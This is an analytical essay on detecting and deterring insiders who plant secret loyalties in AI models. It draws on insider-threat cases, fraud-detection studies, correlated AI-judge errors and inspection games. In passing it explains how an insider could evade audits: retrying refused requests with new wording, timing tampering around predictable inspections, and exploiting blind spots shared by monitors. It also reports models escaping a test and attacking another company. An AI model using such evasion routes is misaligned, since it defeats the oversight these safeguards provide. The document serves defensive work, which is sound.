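Even a report that reaches the right people may not change anything. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

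Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI told Frenkel and colleagues that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognizes "a need to move faster". It said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. It told Reuters it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and outside attackers. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, after the attack.

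Journalists are more likely to hear about warnings that a company ignored than about ones it acted on, so these reports do not show how OpenAI handles a typical concern. They do show that employees can recognize a problem and tell executives with the power to fix it, and still not get adequate action in time. Those executives had commercial reasons to hurry, but no apparent reason to want the security failure. An executive who had ordered a secret loyalty would have a much stronger reason to suppress a warning about it.

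Someone outside the company needs to receive employees' reports and have the power to act on them. In California, the person who reviews developers' own risk reports lacks that power. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that large developers send summaries of their internal risks to a state emergency office, where one adviser reviews them. The adviser can alert the attorney general but cannot compel the company to do anything. An auditor who received a tip could do more if the audit contract let them freeze a release for, say, ten days while they checked the logs.

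Auditors need protection as well. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose clients' frauds came out in another way. Only about 16 auditors had exposed a fraud, so the figures are rough. But the difference is large, and an auditor that depends on one AI developer for most of its income would be aware of the risk. Appointing and paying auditors centrally, as in the Gujarat experiment, would reduce the temptation to ignore a tip.

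### How many people have to keep the secret

People who help to create a loyalty already know what is happening, so they do not need to notice or recognize it. Suppose each has a 10% chance of reporting it in a given year, the recipient has a 50% chance of believing the report, and a believed report has a 40% chance of leading to effective action. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that any one participant exposes the loyalty in a year. If q is that chance, n the number of participants and t the number of years, then:

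chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

With q at 2%, the results are:

| Participants | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 70% | 87% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% | 26% |

A conspiracy of 20 is therefore likely to fail within a few years even if each member is very discreet. AI assistants threaten this safeguard because they can replace human accomplices. They can also search internal records without any colleague learning why. For example, prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recording device had used an internal AI tool to research executives' travel plans. If assistants reduce the number of participants from 20 to three, the chance of exposure in the first year falls from 33% to 6%. To bring it back to 33%, each participant's annual chance of exposing the conspiracy (q) would have to rise from 2% to about 13%.

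The real decline could be steeper. An executive who needs only two accomplices can choose the two most loyal people in the company, and if q is 0.5% for everyone involved, the chance of exposure in the first year is about 1.5%. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but if the company punishes the first person who speaks up, the others may keep quiet.

The formula counts only people who are in on the secret. Someone in finance may also ask about a computing bill, or someone on the data team may find the Olivar conversations. Assistants do not remove these bystanders unless they take over those jobs as well. Faster work also does not shorten the time the secret must be kept. Three people might create a loyalty in a month, but any of them can still expose it five years later, after leaving the company, falling out with the executive or hiring a lawyer.

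Anything that makes a report more likely to succeed also raises q. If recipients acted on 80% of the reports they believed instead of 40%, q would double to 4%, and three participants would have a 12% chance of exposure in a year. Better protections and bounties could raise the 10% chance that a participant reports at all. These reforms become more important as the number of participants shrinks, although no plausible reform would make exposure as likely with three participants as with 20.

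### Whether an AI assistant would refuse or report

An AI assistant that replaces a human accomplice could also replace that person as a possible whistleblower. It reads every instruction closely and has no equity to lose. A developer could train its assistants to refuse to create undisclosed loyalties and to report such requests. Models have already taken similar steps without being specifically trained to. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted regulators or journalists when it discovered serious fraud and had been instructed to act boldly.

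But 1,000 copies of an assistant share the same weights, so if one accepts a disguised request, the others probably will too. Counting them as 1,000 independent witnesses in the leak formula would greatly overstate the risk to the insider, who might effectively be dealing with a single accomplice. A refusal is also less dangerous to the insider than it would be from a person. A colleague who refuses will remember the request, but when an assistant refuses, the insider can open a new conversation and try different wording, or switch to a helpful-only version. Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard unless the company logs them where the insider cannot delete them.

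An assistant that reports wrongdoing would be more useful, provided it does so sparingly. Suppose a company's agents carry out 300,000 tasks a day. If they wrongly report one task in 10,000, investigators receive 30 false alarms a day and can check them all. If they wrongly report one in 100, investigators receive 3,000 and could miss a real report. Assistants can also misunderstand what they see, and one that emailed the police about trivial matters would soon lose its email access.

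A safer design would give assistants a single reporting channel, which leads to the outside auditor and which the company's executives cannot read. The auditor would treat each report as a lead and check it against the training records. The auditor should also occasionally send the assistants disguised test requests to check that they still report, since an executive who can retrain them could teach them to stop.

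## How often insiders have been caught in practice

A company that sends disguised test requests knows how many it sent, so it can calculate a detection rate. The same calculation is impossible for real insiders because nobody knows how many there have been. Armies, banks and intelligence agencies have decades of experience with spies, thieves and fraudsters, but their records include only those who were caught.

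### The cases missing from the record

Suppose an intelligence agency has caught 100 spies among its own staff. It can't tell from its files what share of the total that is. It would be 91% if there were 110 spies in all, but 10% if there were 1,000.

Even a large collection of cases can leave out the insiders who got away. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) bases its advice on more than 3,000 incidents, all of which ended with a conviction or a finding of liability. Those incidents are a good guide to how caught insiders behaved, but others may have got away because they behaved differently.

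The record also makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose one spy joins an agency every year, and the agency finds half of them after two years and the other half after 20. In its first decade, the agency will find only the spies who take two years to catch, so the average delay in its files will be two years, even though the true average is 11.

### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

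To estimate a detection rate, researchers need a group in which almost every case comes to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses a group that comes close to this, the former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen. An accounting scandal brought down one client, the energy company Enron, in late 2001 and destroyed Andersen too. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old frauds because they could be blamed for missing one. Journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) were also looking.

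Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. In any group of companies:

share caught = share committing fraud × detection rate

Suppose that both groups committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so that the detection rate there was 1. Then:

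normal detection rate = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues made this calculation for four signs of fraud. The counts in the table follow from the totals and ratios they published.

| Sign of fraud | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor exposed securities fraud | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
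| The company corrected misreported accounts | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholders sued for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| The US securities regulator took action | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. This implies that about two in three frauds go undetected in normal times.

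The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies holds up fairly well. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, they looked no more prone to fraud. Between 2004 and 2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded, the number of frauds that came to light did not differ significantly between the two groups. That also suggests the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

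The scrutiny is much less likely to have exposed every fraud. If it exposed 80%, the normal detection rate would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. The figure also depends on the data and definitions used, and a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* put it at one quarter. The fraud cases ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone had meant to deceive.

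Applying the 33% figure to secret loyalties would be a mistake. Public companies have to publish accounts under detailed rules, and investors can make money by finding what is wrong with them, but nobody publishes anything comparable about whom a model favors. Exposed fraud roughly tripled when new people with strong incentives looked closely, and this result is more useful here because it is a good argument for replacing an AI developer's auditor from time to time. Andersen's collapse was a surprise, and replacements would preferably also come at short notice, since an insider who knows when the next auditor will arrive has time to prepare.

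### Warnings that nobody acted on

Many organizations already had the evidence they needed to catch an insider but did not use it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects such failures by armies, bodyguards, banks and intelligence agencies as lessons for managers of nuclear facilities.

Their most detailed case is the shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, where Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people in November 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years, and an FBI-led task force in San Diego had obtained emails between him and a foreign terrorist.

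Several ordinary administrative problems kept anyone from stopping him. Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, and the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Each base kept detailed notes on his behavior but destroyed them when he left, and the evaluations that went with him were all positive. His colleagues at one hospital knew that he would soon leave and that others would have to deal with him. The San Diego task force wanted an investigation, but the case belonged to the Washington office, which read only the positive evaluations and decided that the emails were research. After that, neither office watched his further emails, because each believed that the other was doing so.

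An AI developer could easily split its evidence the same way. The data team might know about some odd training conversations, the finance team about an unexplained computing bill, and the auditor about a strange test result. None of these alone would justify an accusation, so one person needs the authority to ask for all three.

Coworkers may also fail to report warning signs. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants, where he could move around unescorted except in the most vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told fellow union members that "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of those union members did. In March 2010 he was under arrest in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan do not report any attempt to damage a plant.

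In one study, 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had previously behaved in ways that worried a supervisor or coworker. That figure doesn't count the people who caused similar worry but did nothing wrong. If 500 of a company's 5,000 employees have worried a colleague and one of those 500 is a saboteur, the chance that any given one of them is the saboteur is 1 in 500. A colleague's concern is therefore a reason to check an employee's training runs, but not nearly enough to justify firing that employee.

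Leaders sometimes overrule officials who want to act on a threat. In 1984, after Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had ordered an assault on Sikh separatists, officials suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards on the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because singling out one community would have undermined her claim to be secular. Two Sikh guards, one of them her favorite, killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for political reasons. But moving every Sikh guard would have punished loyal people for their religion. An AI company that treated all employees from one country as suspects would face the same objection, which it could avoid by applying its controls to everyone.

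The Gandhi assassination also took two insiders. In one database of crimes at guarded facilities, about 10% involved insiders conspiring with each other, yet none of the nuclear security specialists in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Honest staff can also be forced to cooperate. In 2004, a bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together, so thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. A developer that relies on several approvers should give them a discreet way to signal that they are being threatened.

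Security tests can be as misleading as the record of real cases. Guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, earned "outstanding" ratings for defeating mock attacks, and their employer collected $2.2 million in bonuses. In January 2004 a government inspector found that managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings would be attacked and how many attackers to expect. An AI developer's claim that it caught 90% of test tampering would deserve the same suspicion unless outsiders ran the tests and kept the timing secret.

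### How five insiders came to light

The table covers five of the best-known American cases. They are famous partly because they lasted a long time or did a lot of damage, so the delays before detection are not typical.

| Insider | Access | Time undetected | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aldrich Ames** | CIA officer working against Soviet intelligence | About 9 years (1985–1994) | The CIA lost many of its Soviet agents and looked for a traitor. Investigators matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. |
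| **Robert Hanssen** | FBI counterintelligence | About 21 years, with breaks (1979–2001) | The FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that contained a recording of his voice. |
| **Ana Montes** | Senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency | About 16 years (1985–2001) | A colleague reported a suspicion in 1996. Four years later, an investigator realized that she fit the FBI's description of an unknown Cuban agent. |
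| **Edward Snowden** | Contractor and system administrator at the NSA | About a year (2012–2013) | Journalists published the files he had given them, and he then named himself. |
| **Bruce Ivins** | Army anthrax researcher | About 6 years (2001–2007) before he became the main suspect | Genetic tests linked the anthrax in letters that killed five people to a flask in his laboratory. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. |

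Direct checks on these people worked poorly. Ames passed lie detector tests while he was spying. Hanssen avoided jobs that required one, according to Bunn and Sagan, and he searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Ivins helped the FBI examine the anthrax letters. An AI company's chief executive or head of security would have the same advantage as an insider who works on the investigation.

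Screening for sympathy with an enemy would probably not have identified Ivins either. Bunn and Sagan think his main motive was to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, which was his field. Someone who planted a secret loyalty in an AI model might likewise believe it served the public.

Investigators also accused the wrong people. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer before it found Hanssen, and years pursuing an innocent scientist before it turned to Ivins. A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence in the Ivins case could not by itself prove where the anthrax in the letters had come from.

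The decisive evidence against the three spies came from a bank, a foreign intelligence service and another agency's investigation, none of which the spies controlled. People on the principal's side may also know about a secret loyalty, and Hanssen's case suggests that one of them might sell or volunteer the information. AI auditors could easily overlook this source. A reward for whistleblowers should therefore be open to the principal's staff as well as the developer's. Extending the reward would not help against a chief executive who made a model loyal to himself and told nobody outside the company.

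### The xz backdoor

The closest parallel to a secret loyalty comes from ordinary software. Many computers that run the Linux operating system use xz, a free program for compressing files. In 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began contributing improvements to it, and over about two years earned enough trust to publish new versions. One of these, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take control of affected machines remotely.

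Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, found it less than five weeks later. While testing database software, he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. He traced the problem to xz and announced the backdoor on March 29. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most organizations use.

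xz's code was public, but nobody reviewing the project had stopped the backdoor. Part of it was only in the packaged release, not in the main public copy of the code, much as a developer could show auditors one checkpoint and give customers another. Freund found the backdoor through a side effect, and a more efficient one might have lasted for years.

A model that favors a principal wouldn't necessarily be slower, but it could have other side effects, such as odd recommendations or a drop in some test score. Freund could trace his clue to its cause because he could inspect every program on his machine. A customer who notices something odd about a closed AI model can only report it and rely on someone with access to the training records to take the report seriously.

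### Two cases at AI companies

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company used its own models to examine the device and trace it to an engineer. According to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near the room about half a dozen times that month, though he had no permission to use it. The company then installed a camera in the room. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that on October 5 the camera allegedly filmed him checking behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere.

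The FBI arrested him on October 9. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting private conversations, and his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project. But in November they said they knew of no evidence that he had spied or acted for a foreign government, and the judge released him on bail. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded.

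Investigators think the recorder had been in place for only two days, which would make the detection very fast. But Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that prosecutors found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. If so, some of the recordings probably date from well before September 28.

The other case took much longer to discover. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the total at more than 1,000 files. During this period he also talked to Chinese technology companies, and he later founded his own. While he was in China, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office.

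According to the March 2024 indictment, Google noticed a further upload in December 2023 and questioned the employee who made it. He said he only wanted a record of his own work, and promised to delete the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. This led Google to search the logs of his past network activity, which had recorded the earlier uploads, and it found them about 19 months after the first one.

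A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he received a sentence of just under a year for the thefts and is appealing. Proving whom an insider meant to benefit could be even harder if the insider gave a model a secret loyalty, because the model might favor a company that never asked for it.

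Both cases involve information leaving a company, not changes to a model. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately giving a frontier model a secret loyalty. The unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 come close, but they affected the model's instructions rather than its training.

The lack of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that no insider has planted a secret loyalty. If insiders had planted five, and each had an independent 10% chance of coming to light by now, there would still be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none.

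### What helped, and what changes with a model

Insiders in these cases were easier to catch when their actions had a visible effect, when someone else held independent evidence, when old records were available to search, and when someone had the job of following up. A suspicion about Montes led nowhere in 1996, but the same suspicion led to her arrest in 2001, after a second agency's evidence made it worth pursuing. All of these insiders were eventually discovered, so the cases cannot show how often insiders escape under the same conditions. Only the Andersen study has a proper comparison group, and it concerns accounting.

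Investigators also have different chances to catch an insider who plants a secret loyalty than to catch a spy. Hanssen had to keep copying documents and contacting the Russians, and each contact might have exposed him. Someone who trains a loyalty into a model may need to act only once. But an auditor can put new questions to an old checkpoint for as long as a copy exists, whereas nobody can go back to 1985 and watch Ames again.

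Repeated testing helps more when the tests differ. If each year's test has an independent 10% chance of finding a loyalty, ten years of tests have about a 65% chance of finding it. But suppose half of all loyalties depend on a private condition that no current test would meet. The chance over ten years then falls to about 33%, and it cannot exceed 50% however often auditors repeat the same kinds of test.

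New methods can raise that limit for old models as well as new ones. Investigators made progress on the anthrax letters because they had kept the spores while genetic techniques improved. Auditors could do the same by keeping every released checkpoint somewhere the developer's executives cannot reach. A company that releases a 2-terabyte checkpoint every two weeks would add 52 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The copies would need strong protection against theft.

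Finding a loyalty six years late would not undo the advice the model had given or its part in training successors. But investigators would know which later models to examine, and the training records for that checkpoint could show who had been involved.

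## How the safeguards combine: detection, error and deterrence

None of the safeguards examined so far would catch every attempt, so an audit regime needs several. Suppose the cooking company searches its training data, requires approvals, keeps a tamper-evident log and protects whistleblowers, and each of these catches half of all attempts to plant a loyalty. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the company's other examples below. Nobody has measured the real ones.) If the safeguards fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all four is:

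0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

The company therefore catches 93.75% of attempts, although no single safeguard is better than a coin toss.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that one cause disables all four safeguards, and that they work independently the rest of the time. The share of attempts they miss becomes:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.0625) = 25%

Engineers call this common-cause failure. Here it quadruples the number of missed attempts. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness would hardly help, because even with a hundred of them the company would still miss 20% of attempts.

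Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to techniques for making AI safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable. At the cooking company, for example, a fifth safeguard that catches half of all attempts but shares the common weakness would reduce the misses from 25% to 22.5%, while one that catches only a fifth of attempts but is unaffected by the common cause would reduce them to 20%.

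### What the safeguards may have in common

Engineers can overlook a common cause of failure even when lives depend on finding it. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that pilots could still steer if one or two failed, and the aviation community considered a triple failure impossible. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut the lines of all three systems.

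In an AI company, the most likely common causes are a person, a tool or a supplier that several safeguards depend on:

| Common cause | What it could disable | What independence would require |
|---|---|---|
| **One executive** | Approvals, internal monitoring, the auditor's contract and employees' willingness to report | At least one safeguard whose staff, budget and evidence the executive does not control |
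| **One administrator** | Logs, access limits and signature checks | Separate machines and accounts, with nobody holding full privileges on more than one safeguard |
| **One monitoring model** | Automated review of data, code and employees' instructions | Models that fail on different material, and some checks that use no model |
| **One supplier** | Chips that sign records, or the cloud company's account of the computing it supplied | Records and hardware from unrelated companies |

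Forethought similarly recommends that governments buying military AI have it developed with systems from several independent AI companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could not affect all of it.

A company might replace its monitoring model with three from different developers and count them as three safeguards. Experiments with AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better, suggest that this would be too generous. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on the same 400 pairs of answers. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that the judges always erred together. For n judges with average error correlation r, a standard approximation is:

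effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three, that gives about 1.4 independent judges. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Weaker models can provide more independence. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller, freely downloadable ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers. An AI company could avoid this loss of accuracy by letting the small models raise concerns for someone to check, without giving them a vote.

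These judges were assessing the quality of answers, so the exact figures will not carry over to monitors looking for a loyalty. The real situation could be worse, because the judges made their shared mistakes by accident, while an insider could search for material that every monitor overlooks.

A company can measure how much its safeguards overlap by having a trusted team make 100 trial attempts and recording which safeguards miss each one. If the data search and the approvers each miss 50 attempts independently, about 25 should get past both. If 45 get past both, the company has little more than one safeguard. The company would find weaknesses that the trial team can exploit, but probably not the effect of a chief executive's order, unless the team has permission to imitate one.

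### Whether more safeguards can make a company less safe

Extra safeguards can also do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons.

Adding a safeguard can create a new way for the whole system to fail. A plane with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. At an AI company, a new monitoring tool and the people who run it usually need access to the systems being monitored.

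Sagan also expected people to rely on one another. A guard who knows that five others are watching may watch less carefully, and a code reviewer may do the same if an auditor will check the code later. His third reason was overconfidence, since an organization that feels well protected may take bigger risks. An AI company might cut its review period from two weeks to two days because it had just installed a tamper-evident log.

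Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance but showed how much depends on the size of the effect. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and every added guard makes each of them 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition would multiply everyone's effectiveness by some fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. These assumptions lead to very different results for the whole guard force:

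| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which column was closest to the truth, and recommended mock attacks to find out. He also listed advantages of a larger guard force. It has enough people for a two-person rule, and one traitor among 20 guards should make little difference, whereas one among five could be disastrous.

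Adding people increases the insider risk for only some AI safeguards. If a release needs several signatures, one corrupt approver cannot release a model alone. But if 20 people can each edit the training data unsupervised, any one of them could sabotage it, so each person added to the group increases the risk.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasized the dangers of redundancy. He also separated failures that cause one another from failures with a common outside cause. The two kinds need different remedies. If an insider falsifies a log that the auditor uses to decide what to examine, the first failure causes the second, and the auditor needs another source of information. An executive who orders staff to falsify the log and also dismisses the auditor causes both failures, and the company then needs a safeguard that the executive does not control.

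*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. As managers hired more guards, security improved and then declined before it reached the target, because the managers' capacity to supervise had not grown. The guards' reliance on one another made the decline worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself but left the site more vulnerable to a shared failure. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but contains no data on real guards.

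Ghaffarzadegan also mentions a doubt that extra guards are redundant, since each may be unable to do the whole job. The same doubt applies to the cooking company's four safeguards. An approver who sees only the finished model cannot notice odd training data, and employees cannot report what an AI assistant did without their knowledge. Some attempts may therefore face only one or two working safeguards, which would make 93.75% too optimistic.

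For an AI developer, Sagan's warning is mainly a reason to choose additional safeguards carefully. An outside witness who stores the log's hashes adds a check without giving anyone new access to the models, whereas a second monitoring team with full access to the weights adds a check but also several people who could misuse that access.

### How much detection deters an insider

A safeguard can also work by discouraging attempts. Suppose that success is worth G to an insider, that getting caught costs them L, and that p is the detection rate. On average, an attempt is worth:

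(1 − p) × G − p × L

A risk-neutral insider, who cares only about this average, will not try if it is negative. Rearranging gives the detection rate needed to deter them:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If an insider's gain from succeeding equals the loss from being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 50% to deter them. If the gain is nine times the loss, it must exceed 90%. The four safeguards would deter this insider if they failed independently, because together they would catch 93.75% of attempts. With a 20% chance that a common cause disables all four, they would catch only 75% of attempts, too few to deter the insider.

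The common cause reduces deterrence more than it reduces detection. Independent safeguards can deter anyone whose gain is less than 15 times their loss (0.9375 ÷ 0.0625). The common cause lowers that limit to three times their loss (0.75 ÷ 0.25).

Real insiders act on what they think the detection rate is, so a company has a reason to publish how often its safeguards catch trial attempts, without explaining how the other attempts succeeded. Insiders also differ in how much risk they will accept. Someone who believes deeply in a cause might go ahead at a detection rate much higher than the one that would deter an executive who dreads prison.

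### Insiders who do not expect punishment

The threshold assumes that anyone who gets caught suffers the loss. If s is the chance of punishment after detection, the threshold becomes G ÷ (G + s × L). For the insider whose gain is nine times the loss, a 50% chance of escaping punishment after detection raises the threshold from 90% to about 95%, so the four independent safeguards are no longer enough. If only one detection in ten leads to punishment, the threshold is about 99%.

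An insider who hopes to use a loyal model to take control of a government may also expect to control its prosecutors, and so not fear being punished over evidence found afterward. A safeguard can deter this person only if it is likely to expose the plan while courts and police can still act. Opportunists are easier to deter, and Forethought thinks that removing easy opportunities might prevent most coup attempts.

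A state can protect its agent by bringing them home or offering them a new life, but the state itself still risks diplomatic costs and possible sanctions, which Banerjee and Aarne list. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat and colleagues, 2011) suggests how much such costs matter. It models an attacker who decides whether to hide a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. Deterrence would probably require inspecting every container unless the defender could credibly threaten costly retaliation, in which case inspecting some of them might be enough.

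The attacker also has to believe the threat. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) extends the model and warns that threats announced in advance may not be credible. Threats to retaliate for secret loyalties may be especially hard to believe, because a government would have to prove who was responsible. An AI model that favors one country's leader is evidence against that country, but a rival could have planted the loyalty to frame it.

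Banerjee has argued that defenders have an advantage because they need to catch each attacker only once. After that, the company can fire the attacker, prosecutors can bring charges, and other AI companies can refuse to hire them. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, has no culprit to remove and may return in the next training run.

This is an advantage against an insider who has to act repeatedly. At a 75% detection rate, someone who needs to tamper with three models in a row has less than a 2% chance of avoiding detection all three times. But one success may be enough if the loyal model can influence its successors. A state can also replace an agent who gets caught. If it sends five agents in turn, each with a 25% chance of success, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. Banerjee accepts that states are harder to shut out and to prosecute. Catching an attacker once is therefore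 enough only if investigators identify the person or government behind the attempt and can stop them from trying again.

### Why inspections should be unpredictable

An insider who knows when an inspection is coming can avoid it. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who would benefit from breaking the rules. In the simplest version, from *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a violator gains 2 if there is no inspection and loses 1 if there is. If obeying the rules is worth 0, the deterrence formula requires the inspector to come more than two-thirds of the time.

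Neither player can do well with a fixed plan. If the inspector always came, the insider would behave and the visits would seem pointless, but once the inspector stopped coming, the insider would start breaking the rules. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, since neither can then gain by changing plans alone.

The same work describes a more general version that allows for imperfect inspections. If each inspection catches only 75% of violations, the inspector has to come at least 89% of the time to reach the two-thirds threshold. If the threshold is 90%, even constant inspection at that detection rate cannot deter the insider.

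Making audits unpredictable takes very little extra work. Suppose an auditor can examine three of a developer's twelve training teams each quarter. If the auditor follows a published rotation, an insider can tamper through a team whose turn has just passed. If the auditor instead picks teams at random each quarter, every team always has a 25% chance of inspection, for the same amount of work.

In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyzes a harder case, in which the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the insider can count them. Suppose there is one visit in twelve months, the insider plans one violation, and the insider would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding. The inspector's best plan is to visit in January with probability 1/13, in February with probability 1/12 if the visit is still unused, and so on. Each of the first eleven months then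 has the same 1/13 chance of a visit. An insider who acts in any of those months succeeds 12 times out of 13, so the inspector cannot make up for too few visits by timing them well.

Von Stengel also shows that an inspector does better by committing publicly to a random schedule. The insider then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, but is free to break them after the last one. An auditor who promises exactly one surprise visit a year therefore makes tampering safe for the rest of the year after that visit. It would be better to decide at random each month whether to visit, with no annual limit, so that a visit in March does not make tampering in April any safer.

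*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also considers people who falsify the data that inspectors receive. Surprise visits would do little against an executive who can always have false records ready. Von Stengel's inspector catches only violations that happen during a visit, but if an AI developer keeps tamper-evident records, an auditor who visits in April can expose what an insider did in January.

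### Finding the loyalty in time

Detection can prevent irreversible harm only if it comes before the harm occurs, and by April it may be too late. A model could already have misled officials during a crisis, or an internal research model could have passed its loyalty to a successor.

Developers can gain time by delaying the use of a new model. Suppose that the company's checks have a 5% chance of finding a loyalty on any given day. The table shows the chance of finding it before the model starts helping to train its successor:

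| Waiting period | Chance of finding the loyalty in time |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 40% |
| 30 days | 79% |
| 90 days | 99% |

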